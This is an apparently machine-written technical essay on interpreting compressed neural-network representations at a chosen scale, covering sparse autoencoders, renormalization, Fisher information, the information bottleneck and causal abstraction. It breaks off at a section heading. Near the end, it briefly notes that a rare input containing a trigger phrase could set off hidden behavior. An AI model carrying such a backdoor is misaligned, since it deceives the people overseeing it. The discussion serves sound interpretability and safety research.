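# Interpreting compressed neural representations at a chosen scale of abstraction

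## What it means to interpret a representation at a chosen scale

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the program does well on its data. The network works in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. In a language model, this list may contain thousands of numbers for each word.

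Interpretability researchers try to learn what the numbers in a network's representations stand for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as knowing its inner mechanisms well enough to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. Nobody can do that by looking at thousands of raw numbers. Every usable account of a representation keeps some distinctions and drops others, and its scale is how fine the kept distinctions are. A coarse account of a language model's activity might include only that a passage concerns a scientist, while a finer one would include which scientist. The difficulty is knowing how much an account can leave out and still be true of the network.

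### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, but the term is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. "Any function of the input" would treat a mixture such as cat-plus-car as no less a feature than cat. "Any property that people understand" would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model had found before chemists did. The team leaned towards defining a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a single neuron to, though they admitted that this was slightly circular. Three years later, Sharkey and colleagues still listed the lack of a satisfying definition as one of the field's open problems.

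Researchers agree more on how networks store features. Often a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activity. If two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, and their directions are W₁ and W₂, the layer's activity is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. This is an approximation, since some features take up more than one dimension, but it explains a good deal, including how a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all five features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features whose directions are not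 at right angles interfere with one another, and the network can tolerate this only while few features are active at once.

Older tools such as principal component analysis (PCA) cannot recover all the features in superposition. PCA finds the perpendicular directions along which activity varies most, and it cannot return more directions than the layer has dimensions. The sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network, is designed to avoid this limit. It takes the activity x and computes a long list of strengths z, nearly all of them zero, then rebuilds the activity as a sum of dictionary directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength zᵢ. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) uses a version trained to minimize ‖x − x′‖² + λΣ|zᵢ|, where x′ is the rebuilt activity and λ sets the size of the penalty on the strengths. Each dictionary entry is called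 a latent. Researchers hope that latents match features, but the training objective does not require it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, distinguishes four achievements, none of which good reconstruction guarantees: recovering the true features, describing them in words that predict when they fire, identifying computations that the network really performs, and being useful for a task.

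*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) examines open language models of 100 million to 70 billion parameters and places them in a regime of strong superposition, but does not explain why. Bereska and colleagues measure superposition by taking each latent's share of an SAE's total activity, computing the entropy of those shares, and converting it into an effective number of features. They then divide that number by the number of neurons. A ratio above 1 means that the layer represents more features than it can hold without interference. In toy networks with known features, the measure correlates closely with the ground truth (0.94). In small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, the ratio stays at or below 1, so superposition is not universal. Outside toy networks, though, the count depends on the SAE that supplies the latents.

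### The network's cutoff and the interpreter's

An SAE's latents are the result of two compressions. The first happens during training, which determines which properties of the data the network represents. *Toy Models* shows this in the three features that vanish when data are dense. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same kind of network and counts the features that survive. When that count is greater than the layer's width but less than the total number of features, features overlap and some are still missing, which the paper calls partial representation. No later analysis of that layer can recover the missing features. The interpreter performs the second compression by choosing how many principal components to keep, how large a dictionary to train or how many clusters to form.

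Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, call these limits the implicit and explicit cutoffs. The implicit cutoff is the finest level of structure that a trained network resolves, given its size, data and training. The explicit cutoff is the finest level that an analysis tool is meant to resolve. They propose that a good explicit cutoff should respect the implicit one, which means that an interpreter may stop at a coarser level than the network does but should not report distinctions finer than any the network has learned. One of the paper's research aims is to find out how to interpret compressed representations reliably up to a level of abstraction that fits the structure of the data.

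Greenspan and colleagues approach interpretation at a chosen scale from physics, where renormalisation is a family of methods for replacing a detailed theory with a coarser one that still gives the right large-scale measurements. They propose a program of work and do not claim that neural networks are renormalisable in the physicist's strict sense. The weak point is that nobody can yet determine a network's implicit cutoff. They mention some signs of one, such as directions in which activity hardly varies, but grant that these probably capture only part of the hierarchy in the data.

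A network may also have more than one scale. In a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step, the noise level provides a built-in ordering, with broad composition appearing before texture. Language models have no built-in ordering. Their features could be ordered by the length of text they span, since topic and speaker hold steady over long stretches while grammar changes from word to word, but this ordering may not match one based on strength of activity. Greenspan and colleagues expect that a single natural scale, if there is one, will be some combination of those that researchers can now measure.

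### Why no level suits every question

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which to analyze an information-processing system: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to AI, and one of its examples explains a model's behavior without describing its internals. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 percent of the time when it was 29. The likely reason is that the model was trained to predict ordinary text, where the number 30 appears more often. A map of the model's neurons would add little to this explanation, but it might be essential to someone trying to repair the counting, who would get little help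 from the explanation.

Researchers face the same choice when they describe a network's internal parts, which they can treat as neurons, directions, circuits or whole modules. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers usually pick a level because earlier studies did. As an example of a better choice, they cite research on speech recognition, where theories had long held that the brain must cut the stream of sound into segments. Neuroscientists made more progress on how it does this by studying the rhythms of whole groups of cells instead of the wiring between individual cells, because rhythms could segment the sound. They chose the level that matched the operation they wanted to explain, and would have needed a different one to explain how one cell excites another.

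Interpreters are free to choose the question, but the network determines which descriptions answer it, so the choice of scale is not a matter of taste. *Neurobiological Causal Models of Language Processing* makes this argument about the brain: several abstract models may be formally equivalent, but there is still a fact about which of them the brain carries out.

### What a claim has to name

A claim about a representation at some scale therefore needs four parts, as in this invented example: "On English chat requests, these twelve directions predict whether the model refuses, with at most one error in a hundred." The twelve directions are the distinctions kept. Refusal is the observable, the measurable behavior the description is meant to preserve. One error in a hundred is the error budget, the largest discrepancy the user will accept, and English chat requests are the range of inputs.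 Greenspan and colleagues similarly ask for the features, the cutoff, the observable and the budget. They also ask for a bound on how much the discarded parts could change the observable, a property they call separation of scales.

Leaving out the observable causes problems because the same distinction can be essential for one purpose and unhelpful for another. Lamsiyah and colleagues give language identity as an example. One system removes the components that mark which language a text is in, so that a search can match documents across languages. Another manipulates such components to control which language a model writes in. A description that omitted language identity would work for the first system but not for the second.

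The range of inputs matters as much. Sharkey and colleagues report a 2024 finding that SAEs trained on general pretraining text usually lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-format text had one. Anyone who had looked only at the SAEs trained on pretraining text might have concluded that refusal had no compact representation.

### Too coarse, too fine, or in the wrong order

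A description is too coarse when it merges cases in which the observable differs. Sharkey and colleagues suspect that whole layers are too coarse in this sense, because experiments that edit one layer at a time suggest that layers do not divide the network cleanly.

An interpretation is too fine when it draws distinctions that the network does not make or that do not affect the observable. The extreme case is an SAE with one latent for every piece of data. It reconstructs all the data without explaining any of it, because its dictionary just copies the dataset. Most cases are harder to judge. As dictionaries grow, a "scientist" latent may split into separate latents for Einstein and Turing, which researchers call feature splitting. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the network does with the distinction.

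A description can also rank distinctions in an order that does not match their importance to the network's behavior. This mistake is the hardest to correct. If a description is too coarse or too fine, lowering or raising the cutoff can fix it. But if the order is wrong, the detail that matters may be at the bottom of the list, and no cutoff will include it without also including everything ranked above it.

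Suppose a layer records three independent yes/no facts about its input, each equally likely to be yes or no, along three separate directions. The layer represents yes as a positive number and no as its negative, and every direction also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Fact | Values | Variance | Share of variance | Gap between yes and no, in noise standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
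| A | +2 or −2 | 4 | 79.4% | 40 |
| B | +1 or −1 | 1 | 19.8% | 20 |
| C | +0.2 or −0.2 | 0.04 | 0.8% | 4 |

The variances do not include the noise. An interpreter who keeps only the two directions with the highest variance preserves 99.2 percent of the total but loses fact C entirely, even though C can be read from the full activity. Its two values lie four standard deviations apart, so a reader who calls every positive number a yes will be right about 98 percent of the time if the noise follows a bell curve. The two-direction summary is more than enough for studying a behavior that depends on A, but it does no better than chance for one that depends on C alone. For that behavior, keeping only the third direction would have been enough.

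*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves more generally that two reconstructions can have the same error and sparsity but preserve different signals. It also derives the loss from dropping a direction when the aim is to keep information readable. For a direction with variance v, the loss is (v/(v + λ))², where λ is now the penalty that keeps the readout's weights small. With λ at 0.01, the loss from dropping A, B or C is 0.995, 0.98 or 0.64. C accounts for 0.8 percent of the variance but 24 percent of the three losses combined. C still ranks last, and the paper proves that the order cannot change as long as every possible readout counts equally. But once C matters about 1.5 times as much as B, the best two-direction summary keeps A and C. Under squared error, C would replace B only if it mattered 25 times as much.

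Deshpande then tested the idea on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, by training pairs of SAEs that differed only in whether the objective also penalized the loss of readable signals. In three pairs, the modified SAE distorted readouts 10.6 to 11.4 percent less on average, and its reconstructions were no worse. Some readouts still got worse in every batch of test data. The readouts were refitted to the reconstructed activity, but the network's own later layers were not. When those layers were given the reconstructions on a standard test, in which the model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something, the modified SAEs did worse than the ordinary ones.

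## How information theory sets a limit on detail

To drop the least important distinctions from a description, we need a way to rank them. The usual way is to rank them by variance, but the example of the three yes/no facts shows how this can go wrong. Physicists rank details differently, using methods that work for systems as different as magnets and particle collisions. Several groups are now trying to adapt those methods to neural networks, using information theory to replace the parts that depend on physical space.

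### How physicists drop detail

Physicists can predict how strongly a magnet pulls without following every atom in it, which would be impossible. Renormalization is a way of working out which atomic details affect the pull. In each step, as Greenspan and colleagues describe it, the physicist first removes the finest variables, for instance by replacing each small block of atoms with one summary value. The physicist then rescales what remains so that the coarser description still gives the right large-scale measurements. Repeating the step produces a series of increasingly coarse descriptions. Quantities that grow along the series are called "relevant", those that shrink are "irrelevant", and those that hold steady are "marginal".

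Suppose we have a long row of independent random numbers from the same distribution, and we repeatedly replace each neighboring pair with its sum divided by √2. The variance stays the same, because adding two numbers doubles it and dividing by √2 halves it. Each step multiplies the mean by √2 and divides the skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, by the same factor. After ten steps, the mean is 32 times as large, the skewness is 1/32 of what it was, and the distribution looks much like a bell curve whatever its original shape. Physicists call it universality when systems that differ in their details converge like this. This convergence explains how a short description can be accurate, since the details it leaves out fade with repeated steps.

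How useful a simplified description is depends heavily on what it removes. Atoms in a magnet interact mostly with their neighbors, so it makes sense to group neighbors together. Greenspan and colleagues describe a worse choice, using the standard two-dimensional model of a magnet. If a physicist deletes some of the sites and works out the exact consequences for the rest, the remaining sites interact over long distances. The new description has fewer variables but is harder to use, and cutting off the long-range interactions by hand makes its predictions inexact.

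It is much less clear what to group together in a neural network, since the neurons in a layer have no natural neighbors. *Renormalization Redux*, an essay on using these methods for interpretability, lists three possible scales, but leaves open how they relate: the network's width, its depth, and some characteristic scale of the data. A physicist who commented on the essay made the more basic objection that a cutoff must be named and justified before anything can be renormalized. Physicists can often justify ignoring high energies because their theory is only valid at low ones, and interpretability researchers need a comparable reason for their cutoff.

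### Fisher information

Berman, Klinger and Stapleton (2023), in *Bayesian Renormalization*, propose to use the difficulty of telling two models apart. In their scheme, two models are close together if it would take a lot of data to decide between them. The standard measure is relative entropy. If the data y really come from model p, the relative entropy between p and a rival model q is

D(p‖q) = E[ln p(y) − ln q(y)],

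where E is the average over data from p. This is the average evidence that one observation provides for p over q, and it is zero only if the models are identical.

For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time, D is about 0.0002. Suppose someone picks one of the two coins at random and tosses it T times. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, no method of analyzing the tosses can identify the coin with a probability greater than ½ + ½√(TD/2). For 100 tosses, this limit is 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

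Fisher information describes how relative entropy behaves when the two models are very similar. Let the model depend on a parameter θ, and compare θ with θ + δ, where δ is small. Write s for the rate at which ln p(y|θ) changes with θ, and s′ for the rate at which s changes. Expanding the logarithm in powers of δ gives

D = −δ E[s] − ½δ² E[s′] + smaller terms.

The probabilities must add up to 1 for every value of θ. Differentiating that condition once shows that E[s] = 0, so the first term vanishes. Differentiating it again shows that E[s′] = −E[s²]. What remains is

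D ≈ ½Fδ², with F = E[s²].

F is the Fisher information. For a model with many parameters, F is a matrix with entries Fᵢⱼ = E[sᵢsⱼ], and the relative entropy is about ½ΣFᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ.

For a coin that lands heads with probability θ, F is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is 4 if the coin is fair. The formula gives ½ × 4 × 0.01² = 0.0002 for the 51 percent coin, in line with the figure above. For a coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time, it gives 0.48, but the true relative entropy is 1.61. Fisher information reliably estimates the effect of small changes but can be inaccurate for large ones, such as deleting a parameter.

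### Discarding data blurs models together

Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each possible value of a parameter and updates them as data arrive. The updated probabilities are called the posterior. Berman and colleagues show that after T observations the posterior probability of θ is roughly proportional to exp(−T·D(θ*‖θ)), where θ* is the true value. Substituting the approximation for D gives a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√(TF).

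After 100 tosses of a fair coin, the estimate of θ, the probability of heads, has a standard deviation of 1/√400, or 0.05. If we assume that all values of θ are equally likely before the tosses, an exact calculation for 50 heads and 50 tails gives 0.049. The values 0.50 and 0.51 both lie near the middle of the resulting distribution, so the tosses provide little evidence for one over the other. After 10,000 tosses, the standard deviation is 0.005, and the two values are two standard deviations apart.

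Bayesian renormalization runs this process backwards. If a statistician throws away 9,900 of the 10,000 tosses, the curve widens and the two coins become hard to tell apart again. The statistician must then average predictions over a broader set of models. Berman and colleagues show that the equations for losing data in this way have the form of a renormalization flow, with 1/T as the scale. The procedure needs no notion of physical distance, so it can in principle apply to any model that assigns probabilities to data.

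The Bayesian procedure also agrees with ordinary renormalization in a case with an exact solution. In *Bayesian RG Flow in Neural Network Field Theories*, Howard, Klinger and colleagues (2024) studied a network with one infinitely wide layer of cosine-shaped units, which is mathematically equivalent to a simple field theory. ("RG" stands for renormalization group, physicists' term for repeated coarse-graining.) For this network, the Bayesian procedure had the same effect as the standard physical method of removing high-energy components.

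In a model with many parameters, the posterior can be narrow in some directions and very wide in others. A direction with high Fisher information is "stiff", meaning that a small change along it alters the predictions noticeably and a modest amount of data is enough to estimate it well. A direction with low Fisher information is "sloppy". If it has 10,000 times less Fisher information than a stiff direction, it takes 10,000 times as much data to estimate equally well. Berman and colleagues compare sloppy parameters to events at energies beyond the reach of any experiment; two theories that differ only there are equivalent in practice.

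They use a correspondingly simple cutoff, Λ, and delete each parameter whose own Fisher value, Fᵢᵢ, is Λ or less. They tried this on a small autoencoder for images of handwritten digits, though *Renormalization Redux* doubts that results on such simple data extend to models that need richer learning. Howard and colleagues use a gentler version, which averages over the sloppy parameters and treats their values as unknown again. They interpret Λ as a tolerance, so two models count as the same if the relative entropy between them is below Λ. This resembles an error budget, but it applies to the model's predictions as a whole rather than to an observable the user has chosen.

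The bell curve depends on assumptions that neural networks do not generally satisfy. Howard and colleagues note that it requires a large amount of data and certain regularity conditions, and Berman and colleagues assume that only one parameter setting is correct. But swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, leaves a network's behavior unchanged. Many settings are therefore equally correct, and no amount of data will narrow them to one. The theory may still describe behavior close to any one of them.

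### Variance and distinguishability can disagree

The layer with three yes/no facts shows what changes when an interpreter ranks by distinguishability. For a measurement with bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ, the Fisher information about the average value is 1/σ². If two average values differ by Δ, the relative entropy between their measurement distributions is exactly ½(Δ/σ)², so the squared separation, (Δ/σ)², is a convenient score.

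Fact C's two values are 0.4 apart. With the original noise of 0.1, its squared separation is 0.4²/0.1², or 16, so a single reading identifies the fact almost every time. If the noise were 1.0, the squared separation would be 0.16 and a single reading would be right only 58 percent of the time. Averaging independent readings divides the variance of the noise by their number, so averaging about 100 readings would restore the squared separation to 16.

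Variance and squared separation produce the same ranking when the noise is equal in every direction, but can produce completely different rankings when it isn't. Suppose the facts keep their values but the noise is 4 along A's direction, 1 along B's and 0.1 along C's. The variances below include the noise, as they would in a principal component analysis of real activity.

| Fact | Values | Noise | Share of total variance | Squared separation | Correct from one reading |
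|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 or −2 | 4 | 90.7% | 1 | 69% |
| B | +1 or −1 | 1 | 9.1% | 4 | 84% |
| C | +0.2 or −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2% | 16 | 98% |

An interpreter who keeps enough directions to explain 99 percent of the variance will keep A and B. Most of what they keep will be noise, and they will discard the only fact that can be recovered reliably from a single reading.

Most real networks give exactly the same activity whenever they receive the same input, so the noise has to be whatever else varies along a direction among inputs that agree on the fact, such as interference from other features in superposition. A reading is then the activity along that direction on one such input. With noise of 1.0, an interpreter who compares a thousand inputs where C is "yes" with a thousand where it is "no" will easily find the gap of 0.4 between the averages. But the network has to respond to one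 input at a time, and if that input supplies only one reading, its later layers can identify C correctly at most 58 percent of the time. An interpretation can therefore become too fine by including a difference that is real on average but of little use to the network.

A fact can be easy to distinguish in a representation and still have no effect on behavior, because later layers may not use it. An interpreter therefore has to specify a target before ranking distinctions by their use.

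### Keeping what predicts a target

The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, makes the target explicit. It uses mutual information, written I(X;Y), which is the number of bits that knowing X saves in describing Y. Let X be the detailed data, Y the target and M a summary computed from X. The best summary for a budget of r bits is the one that solves

maximize I(Y;M) subject to I(X;M) ≤ r.

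Researchers nearly always maximize I(Y;M) − βI(X;M) instead, where β is the penalty for each bit of information M keeps about X and lies between 0 and 1. Raising β should give a coarser summary.

The bottleneck works well on the three facts if the readings are clean. When a behavior depends only on C, a summary that keeps C uses one bit and provides one bit of information about the target, while one that keeps A and B uses two bits and provides none. Berman and colleagues also cite a 2021 physics finding that, for theories with local interactions, the quantities most important to the bottleneck are the ones most relevant under renormalization.

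The method has trouble when the input X completely determines the target Y. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, prove that varying β then fails to produce a range of summaries from fine to coarse. A summary M cannot contain more information about Y than about X, so I(Y;M) − βI(X;M) can be at most (1 − β)I(Y;M). That in turn is at most (1 − β)H(Y), where H(Y) is the number of bits needed to specify the target. A summary that copies the target reaches this maximum at every value of β.

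Kolchinsky and colleagues offer a different objective that can reach the intermediate levels, but another of their results is a more serious problem for anyone looking for levels of abstraction. Suppose that images show cats, dogs, cars and trucks equally often, so that the label takes two bits. A sensible one-bit summary would separate animals from vehicles. Another summary gives the exact label half the time, at random, and otherwise gives nothing. It also uses one bit and supplies one bit about the label, so the two score equally under the bottleneck, even though a person would recognize only the first as an abstraction.

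Kolchinsky and colleagues show that these problems persist in weaker form when the input almost determines the target. They focus on classification, but interpreters often face the same situation. For example, if a language model always picks its most probable next word, its activity completely determines whether it refuses a request, and refusal is an observable that interpreters want to explain.

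Kolchinsky and colleagues cite 2018 work by other researchers showing that I(X;M), the number of bits a layer keeps about its input, can be infinite when a deterministic network computes continuous values from continuous inputs. Researchers usually add noise or round the values to make I(X;M) finite. Its value then depends on how much noise or rounding they choose, so they are in effect choosing a scale in advance.

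Physicists have a version of the bottleneck that builds the scale into the prediction target. Greenspan and colleagues describe a method for materials spread out in space that summarizes a small region to predict its distant surroundings, skipping a buffer zone in between. Correlations that reach no farther than the buffer do not help prediction, so the summary leaves them out, and a wider buffer gives a coarser summary. An interpreter of a language model might similarly use the activity at one word to predict the text several hundred words later. That would order features by the length of text they span, but a short-range detail can still determine whether the next word is harmful.

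### Levels that predict themselves

Informational closure is a criterion for systems that change over time, and it requires no outside target. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, begin with a detailed process X and a coarser one, Z, computed from it. Z is informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the full details of X could:

p(future of Z | past of X) = p(future of Z | past of Z).

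The analogy is with software. When a computer runs c = a + b, the new value of c depends on the values of a and b. Once those are known, the states of individual electrons in the transistors add nothing to a prediction of c.

To find out which details matter for predicting Z, Rosas and colleagues put two detailed histories of X in the same group if they give the same probabilities for everything Z might do next. The groups form the coarsest description of X's past that loses no information about Z's future. If they predict Z better than Z's own history does, some of the detail that Z leaves out still affects it. The size of this leak, in bits, is the mutual information between X's past and Z's future, given Z's past.

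Suppose that Z records only the language of each word in a conversation with a chatbot. After a long exchange in English, Z's past predicts more English. But if the last message asks, in English, for a reply in French, anyone who can read it will predict French. Z is therefore not closed, and adding the requested language to what Z records would fix this. An interpreter can use closure to find which distinction is missing, whereas a high reconstruction error would show only that something is missing.

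More than one scale can be closed. A Z that never changes predicts its own future perfectly, and so does a Z that keeps every detail. Between these extremes there may be many closed levels, which Rosas and colleagues arrange in a branching hierarchy from fine to coarse. They found such levels in models of magnets, random walks and simulated neural circuits for memory. These would be safe levels for an interpreter to stop at. The choice among them still depends on the user's observable, because a closed level is no help if it omits the behavior in question.

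Rosas and colleagues also define causal closure, which means that someone can control the coarse level by intervening on coarse variables, without knowing the details. According to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across the sciences, they proved that this is equivalent to informational closure. The equivalence would be very useful, because prediction is easier to test than control. But Rosas and colleagues say that predictive states can be read as causes only if the observer sees the whole system or the probabilities stay the same under intervention. Interpreters can record all of a network's activity, but they usually estimate the probabilities from ordinary inputs, and an intervention can create a pattern of activity that no ordinary input would produce.

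### Where the Fisher limit holds and where it fails

Greenspan and colleagues conjecture that a compressed representation can be reliably interpreted only down to the scale where its features are no longer distinguishable in the Fisher sense. If they are right, this would offer a way to calculate the network's implicit cutoff.

If two settings of a feature lead to almost the same output probabilities on every input, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that researchers cannot reliably tell them apart from a small number of outputs. Describing the two settings separately therefore adds very little information about the output, but it is hard to turn this result into a cutoff that researchers can compute.

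Bayesian renormalization is a theory of parameters, which in a network are the weights, while features appear in the network's activity. Greenspan and colleagues move from sloppy directions among the parameters to features too close together to resolve, but they do not derive one from the other. Each weight can contribute to many features and each feature can depend on many weights, so deleting a sloppy weight might disturb a hundred features slightly without removing any of them.

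An interpreter can define Fisher information for a feature directly by treating the feature's strength, z, as the parameter and measuring how sharply the output probabilities respond when z changes. This quantity is closely related to the squared separations in the table, but the renormalization theory does not apply to it. In that theory, T is the number of observations, which gradually settle the value of a weight. A feature's strength changes from one input to the next, so more training data do not settle it at any particular value.

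A cutoff for features would also have to specify the number of readings. Fisher information measures how much can be learned from each reading, and fact C was almost invisible in one noisy reading but clear in a hundred. If the goal is to match the network's own cutoff, the natural choice is the number of readings the network can combine while processing an input. Researchers would have to estimate that number and how independent the readings are.

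The cutoff that Berman and colleagues use has a further weakness, since individual Fisher values depend on which parameters we use to describe the model. If a model's output is a + b plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, then a and b each have a Fisher value of 1, so both seem necessary. But if we describe the same model by the sum a + b and the difference a − b, the sum has a Fisher value of 1 and the difference has 0, so one parameter is enough.

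Fisher values also depend on how the weights are scaled. In the encoder that Berman and colleagues pruned, a neuron passes on a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's output, but it lowers the Fisher values of the incoming weights by a factor of 100 and raises those of the outgoing weights by the same factor. A fixed cutoff could therefore delete different weights from two networks that behave identically.

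Howard and colleagues acknowledge that the natural axes of the whole Fisher matrix would be more meaningful than a separate value for each parameter. They keep the separate values because finding the axes takes a great deal of computation, and they argue that the separate values are a good substitute when most of the matrix's other entries are zero. Using the axes would solve the problem with a and b but not the problem with units. Relative entropy between two complete models has neither problem, so comparing the network's output probabilities before and after a deletion is a safer test.

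Even that comparison is usually an average over inputs, and so is Fisher information. For example, a weight might affect the output on only one input in a million, with a squared score, s², of 100 on that input. Its Fisher value is then 0.0001. A second weight with a squared score of 0.01 on every input has a Fisher value of 0.01. With a cutoff of 0.001, the interpreter deletes the first weight and keeps the second. The simplified network will score well on ordinary test data but may fail completely on the rare input.

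A rare input may be the one that matters for safety, for example if it contains a phrase that triggers hidden behavior. Greenspan and colleagues want guarantees that cover unlikely but catastrophic cases, and they warn about "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink under coarse-graining but still decisively affect large-scale behavior. A stricter criterion would use the maximum effect over all inputs instead of the average. A model with three yes/no facts has only eight combinations to check, but nobody can check every input to a language model, so a search can only give a lower bound on the maximum.

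## When a coarse description is provably correct

After ranking the details of a representation and dropping the least important ones, an interpreter still needs to know whether what remains is true of the network. Causal abstraction defines precisely when it is. Researchers first used the theory to relate detailed and simplified models of systems such as the weather, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to neural networks. To meet the definition, a description must predict what the network does both when it runs normally and when someone deliberately changes its activity.

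### Intervening before or after translating

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the others. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its inputs, neurons and outputs. An intervention sets some of the variables to chosen values, overriding their rules.

Let L be the detailed model and H the simple one. The interpreter supplies two translations. One, τ, turns a state of L into a state of H, and the other, ω, turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H. Then H is an exact abstraction of L if

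τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

for every allowed intervention i. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the simple model.

In a matching task that psychologists use, the subject sees two pairs of objects and answers "yes" if the two objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. For example, the answer is "yes" for a pair of circles and a pair of squares, and also for two pairs that each contain a circle and a square. A simple algorithm for this task computes two intermediate variables, B₁ for whether the first pair matches and B₂ for whether the second does, and outputs "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree.

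Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network that carries out this algorithm. Let a circle be 0 and a square be 1, and call the four inputs x₁ to x₄. Two neurons in the first layer compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), which add up to the gap p = |x₁ − x₂|. Two more neurons do the same for the second pair, giving q = |x₃ − x₄|. The later layers compute

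y = |p − q| − 0.99(p + q),

and the output is "yes" if y is zero or less. The translation reads B₁ as "match" if the first pair's two neurons are both at zero and as "no match" otherwise, and it reads B₂ from the other two neurons in the same way.

An interpreter can test the translation with an interchange intervention, which copies activity from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base). Suppose the base is circle, circle, circle, square. Only the first pair matches, so p = 0, q = 1 and y = 0.01, and the output is "no". Suppose the source is circle, square, square, square, whose first pair does not match. The interpreter runs the network on the source, records the values of the first pair's two neurons and pastes them into the run on the base. Now p and q are both 1, y is −1.98 and the output is "yes". The same operation in the algorithm changes B₁ to "no match".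 B₂ is already "no match", so the algorithm's output also becomes "yes".

After the intervention, the network answered "yes", which is wrong for the base input but is what the algorithm predicted. A table of the right answer for every input would describe the network's normal behavior just as well, but it could not have predicted this mistake.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a larger network for the same task with three shapes, which allow 81 inputs. They checked by computer that the network and the algorithm agreed on all 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and all 531,441 combinations of a base with two. When a network matches an algorithm imperfectly, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions on which the outputs agree.

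They also prove that every translation that groups variables can be built from three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. The translation of the small network drops the neurons in the second layer, merges two neurons into B₁, and merges every gap larger than zero into "no match". An interpreter chooses a scale by merging values, and can use the effect to be explained to decide how far to merge them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues borrow an example from philosophy about a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too.

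### Small average errors and large worst-case errors

Few descriptions of real systems are exact. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, therefore measure how far apart the two routes can end up:

d = the largest distance between τ(L after i) and H after ω(i),

taken over all allowed interventions and all inputs. H is an approximate abstraction with error α if d is at most α. The user chooses how to measure distance, and can give zero weight to variables that don't matter to them. The distance therefore expresses which observable the user cares about, and α can serve as the error budget.

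Beckers and colleagues also define versions that replace some of the worst cases with averages, and the choice can matter a great deal. Suppose the matching network must also handle a third object, a star, coded as 201. When neither pair matches and p is the larger gap, y equals 0.01p − 1.99q, which is positive if p is more than 199 times q. A circle and a square have a gap of 1, while a square and a star have a gap of 200. Given one circle-square pair and one square-star pair, the network outputs "no" although the right answer is "yes".

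Suppose one object in a thousand is a star and the rest are split equally between circles and squares. The interpreter may set the neurons of one pair at a time, to any values that some input produces. The same network and algorithm then have very different errors depending on the measure.

| What the measure covers | Share of wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Average over ordinary inputs, no intervention | 0.2% |
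| Average over inputs and over ways of setting B₂ to "no match" | 0.4% |
| Average over inputs, worst intervention | 50% |
| Worst input | 100% |

The 50 percent comes from setting the second pair's neurons to a gap of 200. The algorithm then fails whenever the first pair is a circle and a square, about half the time. In the second row, the interpreter copies the second pair's activity from randomly chosen pairs that don't match, and few of those contain a star. Interchange intervention accuracy is also an average, so it can be close to 100 percent for a description that fails completely on rare inputs.

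Averaging is sometimes reasonable. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room's temperature to 70°F. Someone could do this by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan won't, so a model of room temperature can ignore that possibility. The argument depends on knowing how people will carry out the intervention and which inputs will occur. We can't safely assume we know either if someone may be searching for inputs that make a network fail.

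Errors can also grow during translation. Suppose H exactly abstracts a simplified network that stays within α of the real one. Beckers and colleagues prove that H's error can be as large as kα, where k is the largest factor by which the translation stretches a difference. This problem arises when an interpreter studies an SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activity. In the layer with three yes/no facts, an error of 0.4 along fact C's direction is small compared with the gap of 4 between A's two values, but it is enough to turn a "yes" for C into a "no".

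### Several descriptions can pass the same test

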